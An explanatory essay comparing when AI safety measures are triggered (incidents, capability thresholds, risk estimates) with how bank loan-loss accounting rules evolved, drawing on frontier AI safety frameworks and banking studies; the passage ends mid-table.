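# Should AI safety measures be triggered by observed harm or by estimated risk? Evidence from bank loan-loss accounting

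## Triggers based on harm and triggers based on estimated risk

AI developers cannot apply every safeguard to every model, and governments cannot restrict every release, so both need rules for when to act. A trigger is a condition that obliges someone to add a safeguard, restrict a model or pause work on it. An incident trigger fires when people observe harm or a near miss. A capability threshold fires when tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, or cannot rule it out, whether or not anyone has used that ability. A risk-model trigger fires when an estimate of the probability and severity of harm passes a set level.

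The choice between triggers based on harm and triggers based on estimated risk is largely about when to act. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed to possible harm.

Banks have long faced a similar problem. A bank knows that some of its loans will go bad but not which ones, and accounting rules determine when it must record the losses. The older rules made banks wait for evidence that a loss had occurred. International rules changed in 2018 and US rules began to change in 2020, so banks now record losses they forecast. The change produced much evidence about what happens when rules are based on estimates instead of observed harm. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on how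 similar the two problems are.

### One model, three triggers

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January. In February, its testers have the model attack a replica of a hospital group's computer network, and it breaks in without human help. The company had named that ability in advance as dangerous, so the model has crossed a capability threshold. No patient has been harmed, and nobody outside the company has used the model.

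In March the company's analysts estimate a 2% chance that, within a year of release, criminals would use the model for an attack that would not otherwise have happened. They estimate the damage at $5 billion. Expected harm is probability times severity, so here it is 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million. (If there are several possible outcomes, the analysts multiply the severity of each by its probability and add the results.) This exceeds the company's own limit of $20 million, so a risk-model trigger fires as well. The company adds identity checks and monitoring, the analysts lower the probability to 0.2%, and expected harm drops to $10 million. The model goes on sale in June. In October criminals get around the checks and shut down a real hospital group, and an incident trigger fires for the first time.

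The risk-model trigger would have fired first if analysts had run their estimate on a forecast of the model before training ended. The triggers can also disagree. Monitoring brought the expected harm under the limit, but the model can still break into hospital networks, so it remains over the capability threshold. A weaker model that can't break into those networks might do more expected harm than the monitored one if the company gave it to a hundred million people with no monitoring. Some harm will also come from abilities that nobody thought to test or include in a risk model, and only the incident trigger fires for those.

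### Why capability thresholds became the usual choice

A capability threshold falls between the other two triggers. Like an incident trigger, it is based on something people have observed, but it can take effect before any harm occurs. In February, though, the testers observed only an ability. Before that ability could close a hospital, somebody would have to want to attack one, gain access to the model, evade the monitoring and find a network with weak defences.

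Developers usually write these thresholds as if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if it needs time to implement them. Its worked example is a model that could advise a malicious user well enough to give that user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the dangerous ability next year and people who never expect it can accept the same commitment. The second group thinks it will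 require little beyond the testing.

Tests measure this ability only indirectly. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build and release the weapon, which nobody can do, so testers use question sets and, at greater expense, laboratory work with harmless substitutes. Most of these tests are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but a good result doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. Developers can allow for this with a buffer, acting when the tests suggest that the ability is near. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did something similar in 2025, releasing models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted on the possibility of the ability rather than on an observation of it, which makes a capability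 threshold closer to a judgement about risk than its definition suggests.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and noted that these could be defined by model capabilities or estimates of risk, among other things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds and examines what each is good for. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, which is what a risk-model trigger needs. Other industries have had risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million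 is broadly acceptable. Regulators often set separate limits for accidents of different sizes. A single figure for expected harm would treat a 2% chance of losing $5 billion the same as a certain loss of $100 million.

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle. A company can estimate the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and hold both to one standard. If it sets capability thresholds without such estimates, it may accept far more risk in one field than in another without anyone noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable.

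Risk thresholds depend on estimates that are hard to make well. There are few past AI incidents to count, and the worst outcomes are rare events, whose risk is especially hard to estimate. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that must stop if its estimate reaches $20 million also has an incentive to estimate $19 million, and the inputs are uncertain enough that it could defend that figure. Capabilities are easier to evaluate, but they are an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. The recommendation is therefore that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and then rely mainly on capability thresholds when they make decisions.

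Capabilities may not be much easier to measure than risk. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed almost equally that a lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.23) and that the limits of existing model evaluations do the same for capability thresholds (1.21). They were still more willing to attach consequences to capabilities. They tended to agree (0.83) that a company should pause if it crosses a capability threshold and cannot put adequate safeguards in place, but averaged 0.00 on whether a risk threshold should be a strict bar to release.

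Capability tests do not remove the incentive problem either. Under the earlier policy of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this gave the company a reason not to declare it.

### What company frameworks and laws use

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents these thresholds as a compromise. Risk is hard to estimate, and the obvious alternative, the amount of computing used to train a model, is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. EU law does use computing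 power, selecting models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations for closer scrutiny.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels. Once a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It uses past incidents as evidence, considering "the historical incidence and severity of related events" among other things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a table of capability thresholds and adds regular reports on the overall level of risk.

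Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's approaches are close to risk-model triggers, but neither sets a level of estimated risk at which someone must act. An aviation regulator compares its estimate with a set number. Google DeepMind instead weighs several considerations and decides whether the result is acceptable, and Anthropic explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

The legal texts that METR quotes are broadly similar. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

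The nine elements that METR found in common across company policies do not include incident triggers, but incidents still influence what companies do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

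### Loans, capital and provisions

A borrower defaults by failing to repay a loan as agreed. A bank's capital is its assets minus what it owes depositors and other creditors. Capital belongs to the bank's owners and absorbs losses first, and regulators require a minimum amount. A provision is an amount the bank deducts from its profit and capital to cover loan losses.

A hypothetical small bank has 1,000 loans of $100,000 each, or $100 million in total. Depositors supplied $90 million of that, and the owners supplied the other $10 million, which is the bank's capital. The regulator requires $8 million of capital, so the bank has $2 million of capital headroom, the amount above the requirement. The bank expects 2% of its borrowers to default over the next year and expects to recover half of what they owe. Twenty defaults at a loss of $50,000 each make an expected loss of $1 million, calculated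 by the same multiplication as the hospital estimate.

An expected-loss rule requires a provision for losses forecast over a set horizon. With a one-year horizon, this bank deducts $1 million today, and its headroom shrinks to $1 million. An incurred-loss rule allows a provision only after evidence that a loss event has occurred, such as a missed payment, so the bank deducts nothing today. If the economy worsens and the forecast rises from 2% to 6%, the expected loss becomes $3 million. Under the expected-loss rule, capital then falls to $7 million, below the minimum, possibly before any borrower has missed a payment. The bank has to find new capital or lend less. If many banks lend less at once, they deepen the recession they forecast. Economists call a rule's tendency to amplify booms and downturns procyclicality.

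### Matching the bank rules to the AI triggers

| AI trigger | Nearest counterpart in banking | What the bank responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Incident trigger | Incurred-loss rule | Evidence that a loss event has occurred |
| Capability threshold | IFRS 9 test for deteriorated loans | A significant rise in the risk of default since the bank made the loan |
| Risk-model trigger | Loss estimate under an expected-loss rule | A forecast of defaults and of the money the bank will not recover |

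IFRS 9, the international expected-loss standard since 2018, requires banks to provision for one year of expected losses on a sound loan and for lifetime expected losses on a deteriorated one. When a ten-year loan is reclassified as deteriorated, its provision can therefore suddenly become several times larger, although the borrower has not defaulted and may never do so. A large jump in what a rule requires after a small change across a threshold is called a cliff effect. A developer whose model just reaches a capability threshold may likewise have to adopt a full set of safeguards that a slightly weaker model would not need. The US standard, CECL, has no such threshold because it covers lifetime expected losses on every loan from the start.

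The match is a hypothesis, and its middle row, which pairs the IFRS 9 test with a capability test, is the least certain. Banks often identify deteriorated loans by comparing today's estimated probability of default with their estimate at the outset, so the IFRS 9 test relies heavily on forecasting. A capability test should rely on it much less. Banks can also check their estimates against long records of past loans, while AI developers have no comparable records for catastrophic harm.

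If the match holds anyway, incident triggers should fire late. Risk-model triggers should give companies a lot of management discretion, meaning that the firm bound by a rule can choose the estimates and judgements that decide whether the rule takes effect. Capability thresholds should produce cliff effects, and companies can be expected to work hard to stay just below them. The banking record can show whether banks behaved in these ways, but showing that AI companies will do the same also requires evidence from the AI record.

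### Four questions for every case

The bank cases and the AI cases can be compared on four points: what the trigger was, when it fired relative to the harm, who decided that it had fired, and what happened at the threshold.

The third question is easy to overlook because a rule can look strict on paper even when the company it binds supplies every input. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed had this problem in mind. Of 98 statements, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and second most strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

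For the hospital model, the capability threshold was breaking into a replica network. The company's own testers decided that the model had reached it in February, eight months before the attack. The company then added identity checks and monitoring, and released the model because its own analysts estimated that these measures would be enough.

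## Loan losses in the 2007–2009 crisis: the incurred-loss rule and the Spanish exception

Until 2018, the incurred-loss rule in the international accounting standard IAS 39 let a bank book a loan loss only if there was objective evidence of a loss event. Losses expected from future events did not count, "no matter how likely" they were, according to *The procyclicality of loan loss provisions* (2021), the Basel Committee's review of research for bank supervisors. The older US rules similarly let a bank book a loss only if past events and present conditions made it probable.

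One reason for the incurred-loss rule was that it limited earnings management. If a bank can make provisions for whatever losses it expects, it can set aside too much in a good year and release the surplus in a bad one, so that its profits look steadier than its business is. Hashim, Li and O'Hanlon (2016), in *Expected-Loss-Based Accounting for Impairment of Financial Instruments*, count this limit as an attractive feature of the rule. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, also credits the rule with greater objectivity, since nobody had to make subjective judgements about the future. An auditor can check whether a borrower has missed a payment much more easily than whether a forecast is reasonable.

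### A pool of mortgages from boom to default

Suppose the small bank from the earlier example made its 1,000 loans of $100,000 each in 2005, all of them mortgages. It has $10 million of capital and must keep at least $8 million. In 2006 two borrowers stop paying, but house prices are rising, so the bank sells their houses for more than they owed and makes no provision.

In 2007 prices start to fall, and the bank's own economists expect 60 borrowers to default the following year. Almost all borrowers are still paying, so the bank has no loss event to justify a provision. It books nothing and still reports $10 million of capital. In 2008 the 60 borrowers stop paying. The bank expects to lose $50,000 on each of them and makes a provision of $3 million. Its capital drops to $7 million, which is $1 million too little, during a recession when few investors want to buy bank shares.

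The bank would have lost the same $3 million under any accounting rule. The incurred-loss rule changed only the date on which the loss reduced the bank's capital. If the bank had booked the loss in 2007, or built up a provision from 2005, it could have kept more of its profits instead of paying them out to shareholders.

The rule also overstated banks' profits during the boom. Lenders charge interest partly to cover losses from borrowers who will not repay. Hashim and colleagues give the example of a lender that makes five-year loans totalling 1,000 at 10% interest and expects the final payment to fall short by about 117. The lender expects to earn 8%, but if it reports the contractual interest, its accounts show 10% until the losses arrive. According to the Basel Committee review, if low provisions lead banks to underestimate the cost of new loans, they charge too little interest and lend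 too much, which can feed a boom.

The incurred-loss rule also had a large cliff effect, because a loan could deteriorate for years without any provision and then require a substantial one as soon as the bank had evidence of a loss. IFRS 9 has a cliff effect too, but according to the Basel Committee review, the one under the incurred-loss rule is worse because provisions started to build up later.

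### "Too little, too late"

Provisions followed this pattern in the crisis. In Spain, provisions for losses that banks had identified on particular loans rose from about 0.05% of total credit in 2007 to more than 0.5% in 2009 (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2012, *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*). Critics in many countries complained that banks had recognised too few of their losses, and too late. The Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, took up the complaint in its 2009 report on procyclicality and made provisioning a priority for reform. In April 2009 the G20 governments asked the accounting standard-setters to improve their rules for recognising loan losses.

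Both standard-setters wanted lenders to account for expected losses, but they disagreed on the method. The International Accounting Standards Board proposed in 2009 that a lender should spread the losses it expected at the outset over the life of the loan. In the example above, the lender would have reported interest at 8%. Banks replied that the calculations were impractical. The US board proposed in 2010 that a lender should book all predictable losses immediately, which would have meant a loss of about 73 soon after lending the 1,000. Many commentators thought it odd to report a loss on a sound new loan. Hashim and colleagues recount how the two boards tried and failed to write a common standard. The international board issued IFRS 9 in 2014, and the US board issued CECL in 2016.

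The case for reform rested on the claims that the rule made banks recognise losses late and that this delay made the recession worse. There is fair evidence for the second claim. Beatty and Liao (2011), discussed in the Basel Committee review, found that US banks that recognised losses later cut their lending more in recessions than banks that recognised them sooner. They found no link between capital and procyclical lending before formal capital requirements were introduced in the 1980s, which fits the idea that recognising losses late does harm by pushing banks towards a regulatory minimum. A cross-country comparison by Domikowsky, Foos and Pramor (2015) also found that lending fell more in downturns where provisioning rules were backward-looking.

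This evidence does not establish causation. Banks that recognise losses early may have more cautious managers, who would have kept lending under any rule. Firms also want to borrow less in a recession, and most of the studies cannot cleanly separate that fall in demand from banks' refusals to lend.

The comparison of US banks also counts against the first claim, because some banks recognized losses much later than others under the same rule. ICAEW also points out that IAS 39 governed only what a bank reported, so a bank that expected a recession was free to build up capital for it.

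### How much of the delay came from the rule

If the accounting rule kept banks from reporting the loan losses they expected, they should have told investors about those losses in other ways. *Accounting for Financial Stability* (Bischof, Laux and Leuz, 2020) examines whether they did.

They first measured how far banks' provisions lagged behind expected losses. For 237 listed US banks at the end of 2008, when large losses were obviously coming, they compared each bank's allowance, the stock of provisions it had built up, with the losses outsiders expected. The outside estimates came from the US government's stress test of large banks and from reports by Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Standard & Poor's, all published between February and May 2009. At the median of 15 large banks, expected losses were about three times the allowance. Across all 237 banks the ratio was about five, but this figure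 is rougher because it assumes that every bank would lose the same share of its loans of a given type.

Outsiders were not simply panicking. Bank of America had an allowance of $23.1 billion, the median outside estimate was $83.6 billion, and the bank wrote off $89.7 billion over the next three years. For the median large bank, the estimate was within 10% of the eventual write-offs. (Those write-offs include some loans made after 2008, and government support affected them, so the match is only approximate.)

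A rule that excludes future losses would be expected to produce a gap like this. To separate the rule's effect from that of banks' incentives, Bischof and colleagues looked at disclosures that the rule did not restrict in the same way. US companies must announce major bad news promptly in a filing called an 8-K. The accounting standard also let banks book a loss only if it was probable, which they usually took to mean a chance above 50%, but required them to disclose it unless the chance was remote. Of 911 financial institutions, only 23 used an 8-K in 2007 or 2008 to warn of loan losses they had not yet booked, and none did so in the second half of 2008.

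Banks could also reveal losses in the notes to their accounts, where they had to report the fair value of their loans, roughly what the loans would fetch in a sale. Some banks were more open there than in their allowances. Capital One had an allowance of $4.5 billion, but the fair value it reported implied losses of $14.6 billion, more than outsiders expected. The incurred-loss rule may well have constrained a bank like this. Across the 237 banks, however, the losses implied by fair values had almost no relation to the losses outsiders expected.

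Banks in the bottom quarter by capital ratio also had smaller allowances than other banks with similar expected losses, by about 0.2% of their loans. The fair values they disclosed in the notes showed no such pattern. Of the two figures, only the allowance affects regulatory capital, so these banks seem to have kept their allowances low to protect their capital.

The European evidence is more direct because a supervisor examined the banks' books. Before taking over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, the European Central Bank reviewed their 2013 accounts under the accounting rules then in force, mainly IAS 39, which required a loss event before a bank could make a provision. It still concluded that 112 of 130 banks should have made larger provisions. The average increase was about 15% of the existing allowance, and the increase at the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi was €4.2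 billion. Increases were larger at banks with little capital. The old rule had allowed these banks to report more losses than they did.

Some of this has other explanations. The Basel Committee review suggests that managers may have been too optimistic rather than reluctant, and that the European Central Bank may have read IAS 39 more strictly than an accountant would, because its job is to keep banks safe. Optimism does not easily explain why weakly capitalised banks reported less, though optimistic managers may also tend to run their banks with less capital. The European figures are also for 2013, well after the crisis that prompted the reform. For US banks, Bischof and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell which losses already met the test for booking. The evidence shows that the rule did not cause all of the delay, but not how much each cause contributed.

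### Changing the trigger without changing the incentives

Under an expected-loss rule, banks don't have to wait for a missed payment before recording a loss. But managers' bonuses still depend on profits, banks must still meet the capital minimum, and managers still fear alarming investors. The rule also gives managers more estimates to choose. Bischof and colleagues therefore doubted that the new rules would have the intended effect unless supervisors and auditors enforced them more strictly.

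Some evidence from before the reform comes from Australia, where from 2006 banks used a forward-looking model for their regulator and an incurred-loss model for their published accounts. Cummings and Durrani (2016), whose work the Basel Committee review summarises, found that the banks made provisions in anticipation of future lending. They also made larger provisions when their profits and capital were strong, and smaller ones when these were weak. This can help in a recession, since a bank that makes smaller provisions has more capital left to support its lending. But it also means that investors may learn more about a bank's capital than about its loans from a low provision.

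Regulators can also weaken banks' incentive to act on losses by letting them leave those losses out of their regulatory capital, as some countries do for certain securities. Bischof and colleagues studied 740 banks in 38 countries and found that banks tended to respond to such losses by cutting dividends, reducing risk or raising capital. This response largely disappeared where the losses did not count towards capital. A trigger with serious consequences for a bank gives it a reason to avoid setting the trigger off, but without consequences the bank has little reason to act.

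An AI developer that triggered safety measures when expected harm exceeded $20 million, rather than after an incident, would likewise still have an incentive to estimate that harm at $19 million.

### Spain's formula

Spain moved the trigger for provisions earlier and no longer left banks to estimate their own losses. Credit had grown very fast in 1998 and 1999, and Spain had just given up control of its interest rates by joining the euro. In 1999 its banks had the lowest provisions relative to loans in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Bank of Spain, which had the legal power to write accounting rules for banks, introduced what it called dynamic provisions in July 2000.

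Banks continued to make specific provisions for losses they had identified on particular loans, under the incurred-loss rule. On top of these they made a general provision, which they calculated with a formula:

general provision = α × increase in loans + (β × total loans − specific provisions)

Here α is the average loss rate on loans over a full credit cycle, and β is the average ratio of specific provisions to loans over the same period. In a boom, specific provisions are below their average, so the bracket is positive and the bank adds to a fund. In a slump, specific provisions are above their average, so the bracket is negative and the bank draws on the fund to cover its losses. The Bank of Spain used records of individual loans between 1986 and 1998 to set α and β separately for six classes of lending, with public debt in the safest class and credit cards in the riskiest. The fund had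 a ceiling of 125% of α times total loans, and originally a floor of 33% of the same amount.

Take the small bank once more and let it grow. The Basel Committee review reports values from a US simulation, 1.8% for α and 0.65% for β, that will serve for all its loans. In the first year lending rises from $100 million to $110 million, and specific provisions are only $110,000. The first part of the formula gives 1.8% of $10 million, or $180,000. The second gives 0.65% of $110 million, or $715,000, minus the $110,000, which leaves $605,000. The general provision is therefore $785,000. If the boom lasts four years and a slump follows, the accounts develop like this (Spanish banks did the sums quarterly, and the floor is set to zero here):

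| Year | Loans ($ million) | Specific provision ($ thousand) | General provision ($ thousand) | Total charge to profit ($ thousand) | Fund at year-end ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, boom | 110 | 110 | 785 | 895 | 785 |
| 2, boom | 120 | 120 | 840 | 960 | 1,625 |
| 3, boom | 130 | 130 | 895 | 1,025 | 2,520 |
| 4, boom | 140 | 140 | 630 (ceiling reached) | 770 | 3,150 |
| 5, slump | 140 | 2,800 | −1,890 | 910 | 1,260 |
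| 6, slump | 140 | 2,800 | −1,260 | 1,540 | 0 |
| 7, slump | 140 | 2,800 | 0 | 2,800 | 0 |

Under the incurred-loss rule alone, the bank would have charged only the specific provision, which grows twentyfold between the fourth and fifth years. With the formula, the total charge barely changes in the first year of the slump.

Spanish banks had to make a provision when they made a loan, without waiting for a loss event. They did not have to forecast losses themselves, because the only forecast was the central bank's assumption that losses over the next cycle would resemble those of the last one.

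The formula also removed much of the reward for hiding losses. When the two provisions are added, the specific provision cancels out, and the total is α times the increase in loans plus β times total loans. If a bank understated its specific provisions by $1, its general provision therefore rose by $1. This offset worked only while the fund was between its floor and its ceiling. Banks also had to publish the two provisions separately each quarter, so investors could undo the smoothing.

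### What the Spanish buffers did

Spanish provisions rose much less sharply than they would have without the formula. Jiménez and colleagues report that specific provisions rose tenfold, while total provisions rose from about 0.15% of loans during the boom to about 0.35% after the crisis began. It is harder to tell whether the formula also sustained lending, because firms borrow less in a slump whatever their bank's capital.

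In the published version of the study, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by using Spain's register of business loans, which covers nearly every loan above €6,000. The data include more than 175 banks and 100,000 firms between 1999 and 2013. Many of the firms borrowed from several banks, and the formula affected those banks differently because they held different kinds of loans. If one bank cuts its lending to a firm more than another bank does at the same time, the firm's need for credit cannot explain the difference. To measure the effect of the rule's introduction, the researchers applied the formula to the loans each bank held at the end of 1998, before it could adjust to the rule. For the crisis, they used the size of each bank's fund at the end of 2007.

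In the boom, banks that had to make larger provisions cut their lending to the same firm by more than other banks did. But the firms found credit elsewhere, and within three quarters there was no visible drop in the total they could borrow, so the provisions did little to restrain the boom. In the crisis, when it was much harder to switch banks, an extra percentage point of buffer raised credit to firms by 9 percentage points, employment at those firms by 6 points, and the chance that a firm survived by 1 point.

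This is stronger evidence than the comparisons of early and late banks because it separates the supply of credit from the demand for it. But banks with large funds in 2007 had a different mix of loans from banks with small ones, and the researchers had to adjust for other differences statistically. Two of the four researchers worked at the Bank of Spain, which had designed the scheme.

### Why the buffers ran out

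The basic weakness was that the fund could run out. In the table, four years of saving covered all of the losses in the first year of the slump and part of those in the second, and then the bank was back under the incurred-loss rule. Spain also capped the fund, so a longer boom added little protection once banks had reached the cap. The central bank had chosen α and β to fit losses from an earlier, milder period, but the recession that began in 2008 was the country's worst in more than 65 years.

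The Bank of Spain responded by letting banks use more of their provisions, lowering the floor from 33% to 10% at the end of 2008 and to zero a year later. Several banks still eventually needed public capital. The scheme's supporters had not promised complete protection. Saurina's *Loan loss provisions in Spain. A working macroprudential tool* described it as a way to mitigate part of the procyclicality of banking.

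A larger fund would have lasted longer, but someone would have had to decide in advance how bad a crisis to prepare for. Fillat and Montoriol-Garriga (2010) had the same problem when they simulated a Spanish-style rule for US banks, using losses from 1987 to 1999. In their simulation, several banks that took government money in the crisis would not have needed it, but the buffer for the banking system as a whole would have been too small to avoid further provisions by the end of 2009. Both results assume that banks would have behaved the same way under the different rule, which the Spanish experience gives some reason to doubt.

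In 2012, deep in the slump, Spanish banks had to make a large one-off provision against their loans to builders and property companies. Jiménez and colleagues also studied this episode, and theirs is the only research the Basel Committee found in its review that isolates the effect of provisions on the supply of credit in a downturn. Banks that suddenly had to recognise large losses lent less, which hurt their borrowers.

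## How expected-loss rules calculate a provision, and what simulations predict

Spain's central bank supplied the loss forecast, and banks only had to apply it to their loans. IFRS 9 and CECL set the period over which a bank must count losses, but each bank makes its own estimate of how likely its borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did. Whether such rules soften or deepen recessions depends largely on how early banks see a recession coming.

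### From a probability of default to a provision

The expected loss on a loan over the next year is the probability that the borrower defaults (PD), times the share of the loan that the bank would then lose (loss given default, or LGD), times the amount outstanding. The bank discounts the result, because a loss next year costs it less than the same loss today:

one-year expected loss = PD × LGD × amount outstanding ÷ (1 + r)

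Here r is the discount rate, which under IFRS 9 is the interest rate on the loan. For lifetime losses, the bank repeats the calculation for every remaining year and adds up the results. A borrower can default in the third year only after getting through the first two, so the bank also multiplies each year's figure by the probability of no earlier default. The formula used by Buesa, Población García and Tarancón (2019), in *Measuring the procyclicality of impairment accounting regimes*, comes to this, where s counts the years ahead:

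lifetime expected loss = sum over all remaining years s of [PDₛ × probability of no default before year s × LGDₛ × amount outstandingₛ ÷ (1 + r)ˢ]

One of the small bank's $100,000 loans has five years left and pays 4% interest, and the borrower repays the full $100,000 at the end. The bank estimates a 2% chance of default each year and expects to lose half of the loan if the borrower defaults. Its expected loss is $962 over one year and $4,284 over the life of the loan. If the economy worsens and the bank raises its estimate of the chance of default to 6% a year, the expected losses rise to $2,885 and $11,904.

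Both standards require the bank to base these probabilities on current conditions and forecasts. Capital regulation mostly uses default rates averaged over a whole economic cycle, which change little from year to year. A provision can therefore rise sharply in a recession while the capital requirement on the same loan barely changes.

Neither standard requires a particular model. According to the Basel Committee review, a bank can choose how far ahead it forecasts the economy, how it returns to historical loss rates beyond that point, and how many scenarios it considers. The bank can also use judgement to adjust the model's results.

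### The three stages and the 30-day backstop

IFRS 9 sorts loans into three stages. Stage 1 is for sound loans, which require one-year provisions. Stage 2 is for loans whose credit risk has increased significantly, and stage 3 is for loans that are already impaired. Loans in stages 2 and 3 require lifetime provisions.

When the $100,000 loan moves from stage 1 to stage 2, its provision rises from $962 to $11,904. The higher risk of default alone would have raised a one-year provision only to $2,885. The other $9,019 comes from estimating losses over a longer horizon.

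The standard sets no numerical threshold for a "significant increase in credit risk". The bank compares a loan's current risk with its risk when the loan was made, so a loan that was always risky can stay in stage 1 while a safer loan that has deteriorated moves to stage 2. Buesa and colleagues list signs that a bank might consider, including credit ratings, the value of the collateral and the borrower's finances. In one of the IFRS Foundation's official examples, a bank moves a loan to lifetime provisions before it has changed the borrower's internal risk grade. In another, a borrower's markets get worse but the bank keeps its one-year provision, because it had allowed for a possible fall in sales when it made the loan.

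Krüger, Rösch and Scheule (2018), whose simulations the Basel Committee review discusses, found that the choice of test strongly affects how many loans end up in stage 2. They warned that banks might use this choice to manage their provisions.

IFRS 9 limits this freedom with a backstop, the presumption that credit risk has increased significantly once a payment is more than 30 days late. A bank can rebut the presumption and keep the loan in stage 1 if it has good evidence that the delay does not reflect a higher risk. CCB, a British bank, says in its *2024 Annual Report* that it reviews each account at least annually and presumes a significant increase in risk once a payment is 30 days late, if not sooner. Buesa and colleagues describe the 30-day presumption as the only stage 2 criterion that is both purely objective and common to all banks.

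The backstop adds an observed event, a late payment, to a forecasting rule. A bank can move a loan to stage 2 as soon as its forecast worsens, but a late payment should move the loan even if the forecast hasn't changed. An AI developer could likewise trigger safety measures whenever its risk estimate is high enough, and also after any incident on a list, regardless of the estimate.

Under a second presumption, described in IFRS Community's *Impairment of Financial Assets (IFRS 9)*, a loan counts as in default once a payment is 90 days late. A bank that relied on the 30-day backstop alone would therefore start provisioning for lifetime losses only about two months before default.

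CECL has no stages, so the bank provisions $4,284 when it makes the loan and raises the provision to $11,904 when the risk goes up. While the loan is sound, the bank must set aside more than four times as much as under IFRS 9.

### Where each rule has its cliff

Abad, Ikeda and Suarez (2025), in *From Incurred to Expected Loss*, calculated what share of a typical European company loan a bank must provision under each rule. In an expanding economy, the shares are:

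| Condition of the loan | Incurred-loss rule | IFRS 9 | CECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Weakened | 0% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Defaulted | 32% | 32% | 32% |

Suppose a bank has 100 sound loans of €1 million each. Ten of them weaken, and then two of those ten default. Finally, the economy enters a contraction, which makes further defaults more likely and raises almost all of the percentages. Under IFRS 9, for example, the provision for a sound loan doubles to 0.4%. The bank's total provisions develop as follows:

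| Event | Incurred-loss rule (€ million) | IFRS 9 (€ million) | CECL (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 loans are sound | 0 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| Ten loans weaken | 0 | 0.88 | 2.99 |
| Two of the ten default | 0.64 | 1.38 | 3.48 |
| The economy contracts | 0.67 | 1.65 | 3.94 |

Under the incurred-loss rule, the provision for a loan jumps from nothing to €320,000 at default. Under IFRS 9, part of that increase comes earlier, when the loan weakens and the provision rises from €2,000 to €70,000. The provision then rises to €320,000 if the loan defaults. Under CECL, the increase when the loan weakens is smaller, from €25,000 to €74,000.

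CECL has a different weakness, shown in the last row. When the outlook worsens, the bank must also raise its lifetime provisions on the 90 sound loans, by €360,000 in total. Under IFRS 9, provisions on those loans rise by only €180,000. Removing the threshold makes each loan's provision rise more gradually, but the bank's total provisions still rise by about €1.4 million from the first row to the last under both CECL and IFRS 9, twice the increase under the incurred-loss rule.

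The IFRS 9 cliff matters more when many loans reach it at once. The loans in a bank's portfolio tend to weaken at the same time because they depend on the same economy. *The cyclicality of bank credit losses and capital ratios* (Fatouh and Giansante, 2023) cites a study of Irish mortgages by Gaffney and McCann, which found that the share of loans in stage 2 rises from 5% to 50% in a downturn.

### A bank that cannot predict the next recession

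Abad and colleagues built a model of a single bank to find out how such jumps affect lending. The bank makes company loans that last five years on average. The economy in the model switches at random between expansions averaging 6.7 years and contractions averaging two. A sound loan is almost twice as likely to weaken in a contraction than in an expansion, and more than three times as likely to default. They based these patterns mainly on credit ratings from 1981 to 2017.

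Each year the bank chooses how much to lend and how much to pay its shareholders. It can build up capital only by retaining profits. If its capital falls below the regulatory minimum, it fails. Regulators also require a buffer above the minimum, and a bank that dips into it has to restrict dividends and new lending.

The bank knows how often contractions happen but not when the next one will start. In every year of an expansion, it puts the chance of a contraction the following year at 15%, even if the expansion has already lasted a decade. Its provisions therefore always allow for the average risk of a contraction but don't rise as one approaches.

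| Result | Incurred-loss rule | IFRS 9 | CECL |
|---|---|---|---|
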